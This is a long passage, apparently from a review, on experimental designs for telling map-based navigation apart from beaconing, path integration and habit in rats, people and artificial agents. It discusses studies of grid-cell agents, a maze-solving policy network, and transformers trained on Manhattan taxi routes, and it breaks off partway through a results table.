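*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known shortcuts by artificial agents. The work started from grid cells, neurons that each fire at many places in an arena, spaced in a regular hexagonal pattern. The scale of the pattern varies between cells, and neuroscientists have proposed that the brain can use these patterns to calculate the vector between two places.

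A one-dimensional example shows how this could work. Suppose one group of cells repeats every 3 metres and another every 4 metres. Each group registers only the remainder after dividing the position by its own spacing. An animal at 2 metres has remainders (2, 2), and a goal at 7 metres has (1, 3). Subtracting the animal's remainders from the goal's and wrapping round gives (2, 1). Between 5 metres back and 6 metres ahead, the only displacement with those remainders is 5 metres ahead, which is correct. The calculation ignores any wall between the two places.

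Banino and colleagues first trained a network to do path integration from its own speed and turning. About a quarter of the 512 units in one layer developed grid-like patterns, although nothing in the design specified them. They then connected this layer to a policy network, which received the layer's current activity and a stored copy of its activity from the last visit to the goal. The policy network therefore had the two quantities needed for a subtraction.

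Several interventions suggest the agent did use them this way. When the experimenters replaced the stored goal activity with activity from a random location in an open arena, the agent went straight to that location and circled there as if looking for the goal. An agent trained without the stored goal activity did no better than a standard one with no grid-like units. Silencing the most grid-like quarter of the goal units lowered the average score to 126, compared with 153 after silencing a random quarter.

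Banino and colleagues gave the agents two shortcut tests. The first was a straightened version of the sunburst maze, with five parallel corridors between the start and the goal. Only the door to the outermost corridor was open until the agent had reached the goal once. Then all five opened, and the agent returned to the start. Each visit to the goal earned 10 points. The agent with grid-like units preferred the doors on the direct route and averaged 124 points, compared with 60 for a standard agent and 61 for a third agent that received its true position as simulated place-cell activity. But the score counts every visit in a 90-second episode, and only the first trip after the doors open can be a new shortcut.

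In the second test, the agents trained in a maze where the shortest corridor to the goal was shut at both ends, so they could not enter it or see inside. When it opened, the agent with grid-like units used it, while the others kept to the longer route they had learned. The place-cell agent had done about as well as the grid agent until the corridor opened.

Training had prepared the agents for the first test in particular. They had learned in mazes where doors opened and closed at random each time they reached the goal. The corridors in the test were new to them, but they were used to finding different doors open. An agent could pass by heading for the goal and taking the open door nearest the straight line to it.

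Banino told Nautilus, in *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells*, that the work gave "a proof of principle" that grid cells are used for taking shortcuts. The interventions support this claim for the artificial agent. It is less clear whether the agent has a map. The agent's code for a place is the same whichever way it arrived, and comparing any two codes gives the direction from one place to the other. This meets a minimal definition of a map and, in an open arena, is enough to work out any new route.

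A vector to the goal isn't enough in a building, where the straight line often runs into a wall. Banino and colleagues describe the agent as combining vectors with a separate strategy for getting around barriers. They also plotted the agent's value estimate, its prediction of future reward, at each point of a large maze with doors. The estimate followed straight-line distance to the goal, whereas an agent that relied on a detailed map of the walls should value each place by its walking distance to the goal. It therefore seems best to credit this agent with a coordinate system and a remembered goal, and to leave open whether it represented the layout.

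In the second test, as in the Dual Solution Paradigm for people, the agents could not know that the unexplored corridor was open all the way. An agent with a full map would have had to guess from the direction, just like an agent with only a vector.

### A goal tracker inside a maze-solving network

The studies above infer a strategy mostly from behaviour or from components that the designers built in. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a strategy inside a network that other researchers had trained. The network controls a mouse in a simulated maze that contains cheese, and at every step it receives a picture of the whole maze from above. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

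Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of these, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the choice even after accounting for walking distance. The mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even if the walk was no shorter. That resembles beaconing, although the mouse also has to find its way between walls.

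About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out roughly like the picture of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. To check whether the policy used them, Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity from a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

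They then edited a channel by hand. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze while it ignored the real cheese. But it was hard to steer the mouse to locations far from the usual route to the top right corner, and moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels together. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers did not find.

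This is unusually direct evidence that a navigating network can contain a goal marker that someone can move without touching the walls. An agent that had such a marker and a crude heuristic for approaching it could pass many shortcut tests. The mouse itself probably has more than that, since it gets through mazes full of dead ends, and Mini and colleagues did not trace how the network handles walls. Nor did they give it a shortcut test. Their mazes have no loops, so there is only ever one route between two squares. (The 2025 paper *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a rebuilt version with randomly placed blocks, a design that can leave several routes open.)

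More recent work has asked what such agents are attracted to. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in mazes seen from above. Some agents had one goal and others had two in succession. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, often unfamiliar ones, and recorded which it reached first. They gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the choice as

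P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 90% of the remaining pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained into them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and an attraction learned in the first stage often persisted after training on a different goal. So an agent that appears to know where the goal is may be approaching anything cross-shaped, or something that earned it reward much earlier.

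### When reacting is as good as planning

How much a map helps also depends on the terrain. *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-written strategies on a 15-by-15 grid with barriers on 30% of the squares. Each simulated day the agent had to get from its home to food in the corner, and overnight about a tenth of the barriers moved. The agent also occasionally slipped onto a square it had not intended to enter.

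The "greedy" agent moves closer to the food, which it detects by something like smell. When barriers block every move that would bring it closer, it switches for a while to a backup strategy, either moving at random or going to the neighbouring square it has visited least that day. Another agent builds a map from its memories of the barriers and food it has come across and uses the map to plan a path, with the least-visited rule as its backup.

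| Strategy | Mean steps to food | Median | Worst day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with random moves as backup | 200 | 37 | 3,300 |
| Greedy, with least-visited as backup | 99 | 33 | 1,800 |
| Yesterday's path, with least-visited as backup | 209 | 155 | 1,700 |
| Map and planning, with least-visited as backup | 80 | 35 | 1,700 |
| Complete knowledge of the grid | 15.5 | 14 | 51 |

On a typical day, the greedy agents did as well as the planning agent. The first greedy agent's mean was much worse because it kept running into dead ends on bad days. An experimenter who watched a few ordinary trips would have had little chance of telling which agent had the map.

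The comparison isn't quite even, because the greedy agents could smell the food from the first day and the planner had to search for it. Excluding the first day or so, the planner's mean falls to 50 steps. Its advantage over the simpler greedy agent also grows with distance, to more than thirtyfold on the largest grids when the agents never slip. When they slip often, the greedy agent can outperform the planner. The planner estimates its position by path integration, so every slip makes its plans less accurate. But the greedy agent always had the right direction, because Madani and colleagues gave its sense of smell no errors.

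## How can a test separate a map from simpler strategies?

A test can give evidence for one strategy over another, such as planning with a map over following a smell, only if the two lead to different choices. The experimenter therefore has to build a situation in which they do.

### Eight arms and four strategies

Suppose a platform has eight arms, one for each main compass direction. Food lies 30 metres east and 30 metres north of the platform, so the north-east arm leads straight to it. There is a lamp above the food. During training, only the north arm is open, and the route turns east further along. In the test, all eight arms are open, but an out-of-sight barrier blocks the old route beyond its first bend.

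Four agents learned to reach the food in training. The map user knows how the places are related, the beaconer walks towards the lamp, the path integrator follows a stored vector of (30, 30), and the creature of habit goes north because that has always worked. The table shows which arm each would take in four versions of the test.

| Version | Map user | Beaconer | Path integrator | Creature of habit |
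|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Lamp at the food | North-east | North-east | North-east | North |
| (b) Lamp moved to the south-east | North-east | South-east | North-east | North |
| (c) Agent carried to a second platform | North-west | North-west | North-east | North |
| (d) North-east arm known to be a dead end | South | North-east | North-east | North |

Version (a) is the basic shortcut test, and it separates only the creature of habit from the rest. Version (b) is a cue-conflict control, in which the lamp no longer marks the place where the food was. It works only if the room contains other landmarks. If the lamp were the only one, moving it would also disorient a map user, which may have happened to some of the people in Wilson and Wilson's virtual maze. Duvelle and Grieves similarly criticize the original sunburst experiment, where a single light gave the rats few of the distant cues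 that map-based navigation normally requires.

In version (c), the experimenter moves the agent to an identical platform 60 metres east of the first, without letting it sense the movement. The food now lies to the north-west. The path integrator has sensed no change of position, so it still follows (30, 30) and goes north-east. This test is easy to run in a simulator, which can change the agent's coordinates directly, but harder with a rat, whose inner ear senses some of the motion even inside a closed box.

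In version (d), the agent has already found a wall at the end of the north-east arm, and the only open route begins on the south arm and loops round. This route starts by leading away from the food, which matters because if it began on the east arm, an agent that had only learned to avoid the north-east arm could find it by taking the next arm along. *Solving the detour problem in navigation* draws the same contrast between a goal visible along another path, which an agent can reach by simply approaching it, and a hidden goal, which may require an initial move in the wrong direction.

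Version (d) separates the map user from all three rivals at once. Combining (b) and (c) also does this. If the agents start from the second platform with the lamp to its south-east, each of the four takes a different arm.

### What one choice is worth

The strength of the evidence depends on how reliably each agent follows its strategy. Suppose, for illustration, each agent takes its predicted arm with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random. Each of those seven then has a probability of 0.2/7, or about 0.029.

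If an agent takes the north-east arm in version (a), the map user and the beaconer were equally likely to do so, and the ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1. The choice favours neither. The same choice in version (b) gives

0.8 / (0.2/7) = 28

so it favours the map over the beacon by 28 to 1. It still doesn't favour the map over path integration, since the path integrator would also go north-east. And if the agent goes west in version (b), the result is uninformative again, because west was an equally unlikely mistake for both.

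Ratios from separate choices multiply if the errors are independent, so two north-east choices in version (b) would favour the map by 28 × 28 = 784 to 1. Real choices are rarely independent. If an agent repeats its first choice half the time and otherwise chooses afresh, a map user that first went north-east does so again with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and a beaconer with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.029 = 0.514. The second choice multiplies the ratio by only 1.75, giving a total of 49 to 1.

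Testing more animals doesn't help if they all share the same bias. For example, home cages to the north-east might attract every animal that heads for beacons. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the cages attract them as strongly as the lamp did, the evidence for the map can never exceed 10 to 1, however many animals go north-east.

The assumption that errors spread evenly is also too simple for path integration. Small mistakes in distance and direction should send an agent into arms near the correct one much more often than into arms behind it. According to Duvelle and Grieves, computer models that add up vectors produce this graded pattern in sunburst mazes. Tolman's rats took the arms beside the shortcut less often than chance, which is hard to explain with noisy path integration. An experimenter who records every arm chosen can therefore learn from errors as well as successes.

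### The controls in practice

An experiment by Ritchie shows why one control is rarely enough. Duvelle and Grieves report that Ritchie trained rats from one side of a sunburst maze and tested them from the opposite side, as in version (c). Of 42 rats, 24 took the outermost arm on the side where the food had been. They may have known roughly where the food was, but they were probably heading for a brightly lit wall. In a preliminary test without the lit wall, the rats showed no preference for any arm. Changing the start had controlled for habit but not for beaconing, as in the table.

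*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used two controls with artificial agents that learned to run along a track and stop in a reward zone. The cue marking the zone was missing on half the trials, but the agents still stopped in the right place, so they didn't need it. They might still have been timing the run instead of measuring distance. An agent that had learned to stop after 10 seconds would run twice as far at double the speed. The agents stayed accurate at speeds they had not been trained on, which rules out timing and supports path integration.

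### Rats, people and algorithms in one maze

A route across an open maze provides dozens of observations per trip, while a choice among eight arms provides only one. De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, used such a maze to test nine rats, 18 people and three kinds of learning algorithm. The maze was a grid of 10 by 10 squares with a hidden goal, and removing squares left impassable gaps. The rats ran on a real platform two metres wide, and the people explored a virtual copy through a headset. After training on the complete grid, all of them faced 25 layouts in the same order. They made ten trips in each layout, each from a different start, with 45 seconds to reach the goal.

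The design included several of the controls above. Nothing visible marked the goal, and the experimenters rubbed chocolate milk, the rats' reward, into the wells of the other squares to make scent less useful. A black curtain along one side was the only deliberate landmark. Between sessions, the experimenters turned the curtain by 90 degrees and moved the goal with it, so other cues in the room would mislead a rat. They placed the rats at each new start by hand. Many layouts had dead ends, or barriers that forced the rats to move away from the goal before turning back toward it.

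The three algorithms differ in what they store. The model-free agent stores a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each square *s*, which estimates the future reward from taking that action there. After each step, to a square *s*′ with reward *r*, it corrects the value:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions available in *s*′. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value. It has no record of which squares connect. A blocked route therefore makes many stored values wrong at once, and the agent has to relearn them by experience (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024, *Predictive representations*).

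The successor-representation agent stores a table *M* of how often it expects to visit each square in future, starting from each other square, with later visits counting for less:

*M* = *I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + …

*T* holds the probabilities of moving from one square to another in a single step, given how the agent usually behaves, and *I* counts the square where it starts. The value of a square combines these expected visits with the reward *R* at each place:

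*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′)*R*(*s*′)

If the food moves, the agent only has to change *R* and can use its existing predictions at once, but if a barrier moves, those predictions are out of date. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the goal lies three steps along the agent's usual path. The table entry is then 0.9³, or about 0.73, and it is still the same just after someone removes a square from that path. The agent corrects it only by making new trips.

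The model-based agent stores the layout itself, with a 1 for every square that is present and a 0 for every square that is missing. It updates these entries when it reaches neighbouring squares. To choose a step, it searches for the shortest route through the squares marked 1:

next square = the neighbour *s*′ with the smallest *d*(*s*′, goal)

where *d* is the length of that route. Removing a square changes one entry, and the next search takes it into account.

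The model-based agent clearly has a map, and the model-free agent doesn't. The successor representation falls in between, because it records how places are related, but only as past trips connected them. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* calls it a "predictive map". These categories don't exactly match the contrast between map and habit. *Spatial Representations in the Human Brain* points out that a representation of a place can trigger a habit, and that an agent can plan using learned associations between landmarks.

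To compare the algorithms with the animals, de Cothi and colleagues made each algorithm follow routes that rats and people had taken. At every step they converted the algorithm's values into probabilities for the available moves and noted the probability of the move the animal made. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole route, which can separate two algorithms that might score the same on whether the trip succeeded. If one algorithm gives each actual move a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.4, a route of 20 moves favours the first by 1.25²⁰, or about 87 to 1.

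The successor representation best fitted the routes taken on 70% of the human trips and 60% of the rats' trips. It was the best fit for every person and every rat, and the model-free agent consistently fitted worst. Judged by success rates alone, people would have looked more like the model-based agents. On the last five trips in each layout, they reached the goal about as often as the simulated model-based agents did, and those agents were the closest to human performance overall.

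On the first five trips in a new layout, however, people's routes were closest to those of the model-based agents. People may have planned at first and relied on stored predictions later. But later trips also began from starting points that required longer and more winding routes, so the experiment can't separate the effects of practice and difficulty.

These results are strong evidence against a purely model-free account in this maze, but weaker evidence that rats and people use a successor representation, because it was compared with only two other algorithms. All three were given their exact location, which the rats and people had to work out. The algorithms also optimized only for short routes to reward, whereas a rat may prefer the edge of a maze because it feels safer there. A planner that also accounted for safety might have fitted the rats better than all three. De Cothi and colleagues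 add that model-free agents might do better in other layouts, since the ones they tested included many dead ends.

### Directions through Manhattan

A study of sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a series, used detours in a similar way. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of taxi rides in Manhattan. Each route listed the origin, the destination and the compass direction of every move. The models never received a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

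The models gave very good directions. On trips outside its training data, a model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal move it had ranked lowest, while keeping the destination reachable. The table shows the share of routes that stayed on real streets and reached the destination.

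| Chance of a detour at each move | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 51% |

The shortest-path model was even more fragile than the second row suggests. Its training routes averaged about 38 moves, and a trip of that length has a 68% chance of having no detours when each move carries a 1% risk. Since 66% of the routes were valid, a single detour was probably enough to make most of the affected routes invalid.

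Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over one another. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map and attributed the failures under detours to this incoherence.

The original random-walk model may have failed partly because it had too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) later trained models on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With random detours at 75% of moves, 85% of the standard model's routes were valid, compared with 74% for the original random-walk model under random detours. Training the model to also predict its own next internal state raised the share of valid routes to 95%.

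Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the original random-walk model. They could read the current intersection from the model's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they altered the activity to represent a different intersection, the model usually output the right move for the new position. Its failures came mainly from errors in tracking its position on the map.

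A single forced move did little damage, but repeated detours left the model far from its destination after many moves, which rarely happened in training. In that situation, its internal signal for the current intersection weakened, and signals for other intersections could lead it to choose a street that did not exist. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, success in the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This shows that the model could make better use of a map it already had, but the improvement is modest, so the weak signal may not explain every failure.

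By contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of intersections from the shortest-path model to the same standard, and the model never succeeded in their detour test. It did have an internal compass that pointed roughly towards the destination and influenced its moves, much like the goal vectors of simpler agents. If failing the detour test means having no map, the test was correct for this model but gave a false negative for the random-walk model.

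Another of the original tests was meant to check whether a model treats two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, as the same situation. Such a model should accept the same continuations after both routes, but the random-walk model failed about half the time. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 such pairs and found that the model had identified the shared intersection correctly in every one, including the 94 that failed. The failures arose later, during long continuations, so the test was not measuring what its designers intended. When the researchers kept the two routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

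However, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that some sequence models rely on cruder distinctions. The study gave trained models small new tasks and examined how they generalised. On Othello, the models tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, even when the pieces stood in different places. The taxi model also had similar internal codes for intersections with the same legal moves, but it could tell them apart. A model that tends to group situations by legal moves may therefore still have a map.

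### The cost of a harder test

Every control makes the test less like training. Moving the lamp, carrying the agent to another platform and closing an arm can all make a map user explore, hesitate or become disoriented, as the sunburst experiments showed with rats. The taxi model failed for a comparable reason, although anxiety can't explain a network's failure.

With the original figures in the eight-arm example, a north-east choice in version (b) favours the map over the beacon by 28 to 1, and a choice of any other arm favours the beacon by about 5 to 1. If the changes instead confuse both agents so much that each takes its predicted arm with probability only 0.3 and each of the others with probability 0.1, a north-east choice favours the map by only 3 to 1. Any other choice then favours the beacon by just 1.3 to 1, so a failure in such a test gives almost no evidence about whether the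 agent has a map.

Experimenters can make a test less novel without showing the agent the correct route. In Harley's sunburst maze, the extra arms were visible but blocked throughout training, so seeing them at the test was no surprise. De Cothi and colleagues changed the layout so often that the agents got used to change. But an agent that has practised on many layouts may have learned a general way of getting round barriers, which makes a new route weaker evidence of a map.

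A separate control can directly measure how much changes to the maze confuse the agents. The experimenter makes the same changes but puts the food in plain view, so that reaching it requires no map. If agents that normally approach visible food now wander or freeze, their failures in the main test probably have the same cause. If they go straight to it, novelty alone is a much less convincing explanation for their failure to find the hidden food.

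## Why would an agent that knows the layout ignore the shortcut?

If an agent takes the old route, and the changes to the maze haven't confused it, it may have no map. It may also have a map but keep to the old route for a reason unrelated to spatial knowledge, like the people who took more shortcuts once someone asked them for the shortest path. An experimenter can tell which explanation is right by removing the other possible causes one at a time and repeating the test.

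| Why the agent keeps to the old route | What would remove the cause |
|---|---|
| It never notices the opening | Mark the opening, or start the agent facing it |
| Training has removed its tendency to explore, and the old route still earns reward | Block the old route, or lead the agent through the passage once |
| It has already settled on a complete plan | Open the passage before the agent starts to plan |
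| It has learned a habit for each trained goal | Train it with many goals and starting points |
| The longer route costs it nothing | Charge for every step during training, or ask for the shortest route |
| Its memory holds the layout in a form that the policy can't use | Supply the same information in another form |

Some of these remedies change only the test. If a frozen agent ignores the gap until the experimenter turns it to face the gap, then goes through, it already had everything else it needed. Training with more goals produces a different agent. If that agent passes, this kind of network can learn to take shortcuts, but the first agent may still have had no map. Penalizing the long route more heavily on the day of the test won't motivate a frozen agent either, because its weights no longer respond to reward. People and language models are easier to work with because they can follow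 a new instruction.

The remedies can also change what the experiment tests. An agent that has walked through the passage once is no longer choosing a new route when it takes the shortcut, and blocking the old route turns the experiment into a detour test.

### An opening that appears on one trip in ten

Liu and Borisyuk varied how often their agents met an open shortcut. At the start of each training trip, the pink wall was open with probability *p*. Each agent kept the same *p* throughout training, and the values ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 across agents. Training continued for six million steps after an agent began to reach the target regularly.

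All the agents soon learned the best route for trips on which the wall was closed. When it was open, agents with *p* of 0.3 or more eventually used the shortcut nearly every time, but agents with *p* = 0.1 used it only about half the time. The agents with *p* = 0.1 had little to gain from using it more often. Missing half of the open shortcuts added a few steps to 5% of their training trips, whereas an agent with *p* = 0.8 that missed half would have taken extra steps on 40%. Liu and Borisyuk think that all the agents might have reached the best policy with more training.

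The researchers drew a heat map for each of the 64 nodes in the recurrent layer to see what the agents had learned about position. Each map showed the node's average activity across a 30-by-30 grid of the arena. They then measured the standard deviation of the activity inside every 5-by-5 window and averaged the results. A low score means that a node responds similarly at neighbouring places, which makes it a more consistent guide to position. The scores fell sharply early in training and levelled off at about the time the agents mastered the closed arena, but shortcut use kept rising long afterwards.

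A position code works like a pair of coordinates. It doesn't show which places connect, so we can't conclude from it that the agents already had a map containing the shortcut and were slow to use it. Two agents could have identical codes for the areas on either side of the pink wall, while only one represented that it could walk between those areas when the wall was gone. The wall also changed from trip to trip, so a useful map would have to include its current state.

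Sensitivity to the wall followed shortcut use more closely. Liu and Borisyuk compared each node's heat maps from 50 trips with the wall closed and 50 with it open. Early in training, the difference between the two maps shrank, especially in agents that seldom saw the pink wall. By the end, the order had reversed, and the agents that nearly always took the shortcut had the strongest response to the wall, although they had seen it least. Liu and Borisyuk infer that using a landmark builds a stronger representation of it than merely seeing it often. However, an agent that takes the shortcut moves differently when the wall is open, which could itself make the heat maps differ.

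They also looked for activity specific to a route. Before an agent enters the corridor, it may be heading for the long way in or for the shortcut. Liu and Borisyuk took the activity patterns from these two groups of trips, paired them so that the total distance between partners was as small as possible, and calculated

separation = total distance between partners / (number of pairs × largest distance between any two patterns)

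Separation rose steadily during training, along with shortcut use. Since the pink wall is visible only when the shortcut is closed, the agents might have been responding only to what they saw. To check, the researchers made all the agents replay the moves of one agent that took the shortcut about 60% of the time, so they all saw the same views. Separation still grew with training, although the differences between agents with different *p* shrank or disappeared.

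Liu and Borisyuk interpret this as a code for the planned route. But the agents in the replay had not chosen their moves, so their activity can't have reflected only their own plans. Trips to the two entrances also involve somewhat different places and headings, and a better-trained network may distinguish these more sharply. The researchers suggest silencing the nodes involved as future work, which would help settle the question.

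Even with *p* = 0.1, the passage was open on a tenth of the training trips, so the agents had seen it before, and a policy with no map could have learned to turn there whenever the pink wall was missing. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the agents had maps. It does show that an agent can master an arena and still use a passage it has met many times only half the times it is open.

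Liu and Borisyuk's work was prompted by a study in which people from Padua, which has maze-like streets, took more shortcuts in the Dual Solution Paradigm than people from Salt Lake City, which is laid out as a grid. Liu and Borisyuk predict that leading people through the middle of the paradigm's maze a few times before the test would make them much more likely to take shortcuts. These walks would also show people that the middle corridors are open, so an increase in shortcuts wouldn't prove that they had known the layout all along.

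### When the old route still pays

An agent that learns from reward may have almost no reason to prefer a shorter route. In the example of the 70-metre corridor and the 50-metre passage, suppose the agent covers one metre per step and earns a reward of 1 at the food. The value of each trip from the start depends on the discount factor γ.

| γ | Old route, 70 steps | Shortcut, 50 steps | Gain from the shortcut |
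|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 22% |
| 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

Without discounting or a step penalty, the two routes are equally good, so an agent with a perfect map could reasonably take either.

A learning agent without a map can find out that a shortcut gives more reward only by trying it. If entering the new passage takes three unusual moves in a row and training has reduced the probability of each to 1%, the agent will enter about once in a million attempts. Blocking the old route forces the agent to search because the reward stops, but opening a shortcut doesn't, because the old route still gives the same reward.

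In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained agents to reach a goal in a simulated maze where stepping into lava ended the attempt. After ten million training steps, the lava became harmless, which opened a shorter route across it. Balloch compared ten methods of encouraging exploration and a baseline that used the same learning algorithm without them. All the agents kept learning after the change, so the experiment measured whether they ever discovered the shortcut, not what they did at their first opportunity.

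Four of the methods failed to find the shortcut consistently. One of them, ICM, rewards the agent for reaching situations it predicts badly, and another, NoisyNets, adds random noise to the network's weights. RE3, which rewards the agent for visiting a wide variety of situations, was among the more successful methods. Balloch concludes that diverse experience matters most for finding a shortcut, and suggests that the other agents missed it because their performance never dropped. Many training schemes reduce exploration over time. Balloch left exploration on, and thinks that otherwise most or even all of the agents might have ignored the shortcut.

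An agent can miss the shortcut and still earn a high reward. Balloch measured, among other things, how many steps an agent needed after the change to reach 95% of the best performance. Six of the eleven set-ups took about 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs, and these included ICM and another method that often missed the shortcut. Most likely, the old route already scored close to the maximum, so the agents met the criterion without changing anything. Researchers therefore have to record an agent's route to know whether it took the shortcut.

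A map wouldn't have helped much in this maze. The lava looked the same before and after the change, so an agent could discover that it was safe only by stepping on it. An agent that knew the position of every wall and patch of lava would have had good reason to avoid the lava.

Balloch's tests of Dreamer fit this explanation. Dreamer learns a model of its world and trains its policy partly on imagined trips. It never found the shortcut, although a simpler agent without such a model did. Balloch does not establish why, but Dreamer's model had presumably learned that lava ends a trip, so every imagined crossing would have failed. Balloch's WorldCloner, which stores the rules of its world as explicit statements and revises them when an observation contradicts them, adapted faster than the simpler agent.

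Long training can also damage the agent's knowledge of the layout. Balloch compares an agent with a commuter who drives the same way to work every day and ends up with a mental map of little else. A model that learns mostly from the usual route may become inaccurate everywhere else. The agent could then fail a shortcut test because it no longer has an adequate map. Testing frozen copies of the agent from several stages of training, as Liu and Borisyuk did, could reveal this.

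An agent that plans may also stop looking for improvements. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers could follow the agent's plan in its internal activity. When they added a wall across the best route during a game, the agent could change its plan. When they removed a wall to open a better route, the plan changed in only some levels. The researchers conjecture that the agent treats some plans as complete and stops searching. A simple check would be to remove the wall before the agent's first move. If the agent then planned the better route, that would show it was able to find it.

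### Objects passed but never sought

A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty will ignore the food and water it passes in a maze. If the experimenter later returns it to the maze hungry, it hurries to the food. Psychologists have called this latent learning since the 1920s, because the rat learned something it had no use for at the time. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that artificial agents mostly lack this ability.

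They argue that training rewards an agent in situation *x* with goal *t* for learning the correct action, *f*(*x*, *t*). Training does not require the agent to work out *f*(*x*, *t*′), the action that would have been correct if it had been looking for a different object, *t*′. The agent may pass the second object hundreds of times and learn only how to get to the first.

To test this, they built mazes containing 20 objects each. In every maze, the agents practised finding 15 of the objects and only passed the other five, which differed from maze to maze. An agent could see an area of 5 by 5 squares around itself. In the test, it had to go to one of the five objects it had never had as a goal in that maze.

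One group of agents learned by reinforcement in 3,072 mazes, with five successive goals in each episode. Some mazes came up much more often than others. Another group learned by imitation in 100 smaller mazes, predicting the next item in a text record of views and ideal moves. Both groups were much worse at finding the five objects they had passed than at finding trained objects from new starting points. They sometimes succeeded, but an agent wandering around a maze will find some objects by chance.

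Lampinen and colleagues then gave agents access to records of past episodes, at least one of them relevant, both during training and in the test. The imitation agents received only relevant episodes, while the reinforcement agents also received some unrelated ones and had to work out which would help. With these records, both kinds of agent found the passed objects significantly more often, though still much less often than the trained ones. The reinforcement agents also had to learn how to use the records, which helped them little or not at all if they had trained with a single goal per episode or in only 100 mazes.

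The improvement shows that, given the right information, the agents could understand the request and walk to an object they had passed. Without retrieval, they lacked that information in a usable form. They might have stored it in their weights where the policy could not use it, or they might never have stored it.

In a simpler task, Lampinen and colleagues could tell whether a network lacked information or couldn't use it. They trained the network on 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigned a code symbol to each of 40 input symbols. For some codebooks, certain symbol pairs appeared in the definition but never in a message that the network had to encode during training. The trained network could recite the full definition when given the codebook's name, so it had stored the pairs. It could also encode messages with those pairs if the definition was in its input. Without the definition, it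 scored close to zero on them.

The mazes had no such recall test, so those failures could be of either kind. The reinforcement agents were trained to reconstruct what they saw and read, but an agent can do that without remembering where an object is. The imitation agents learned to predict views as well as moves, so a researcher could lead one along the route to an object it had never sought and check whether it predicts that the object is about to appear. If it does but can't find the object when asked, it has knowledge that it isn't using.

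Success with retrieval doesn't prove that an agent has a map either. For the imitation agents, the experimenters had to choose past episodes that began at or near the agent's current starting point and in which the object was a goal or in view. An agent could follow the old path until it saw the object, without knowing how the rest of the maze is laid out.

Training on goals may also prevent a map from forming. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small language models on routes through grids. A model trained on random walks developed a map-like representation, while one trained on shortest paths to goals relied on a strategy tied to the path. The goal-trained model handled new cases better after further training on exploratory routes, but it kept its old strategy. If such a model fails a shortcut test, it may really lack a map. Varied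 experience may need to come early in training for a map to form.

### The same experience in a different format

Researchers can change the form of a language-model agent's memory without retraining the agent. In *Thinking on Maps*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) had such agents explore simplified maps of districts in 15 cities. Each map was a 20-by-20 grid, and an agent saw only a 5-by-5 area at a time. After visiting every landmark, the agent answered four-option multiple-choice questions about directions, distances and the shortest of several routes.

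The agents explored in the same way each time, but their records of what they had seen took different forms. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| Record available to the model | Shortest route | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
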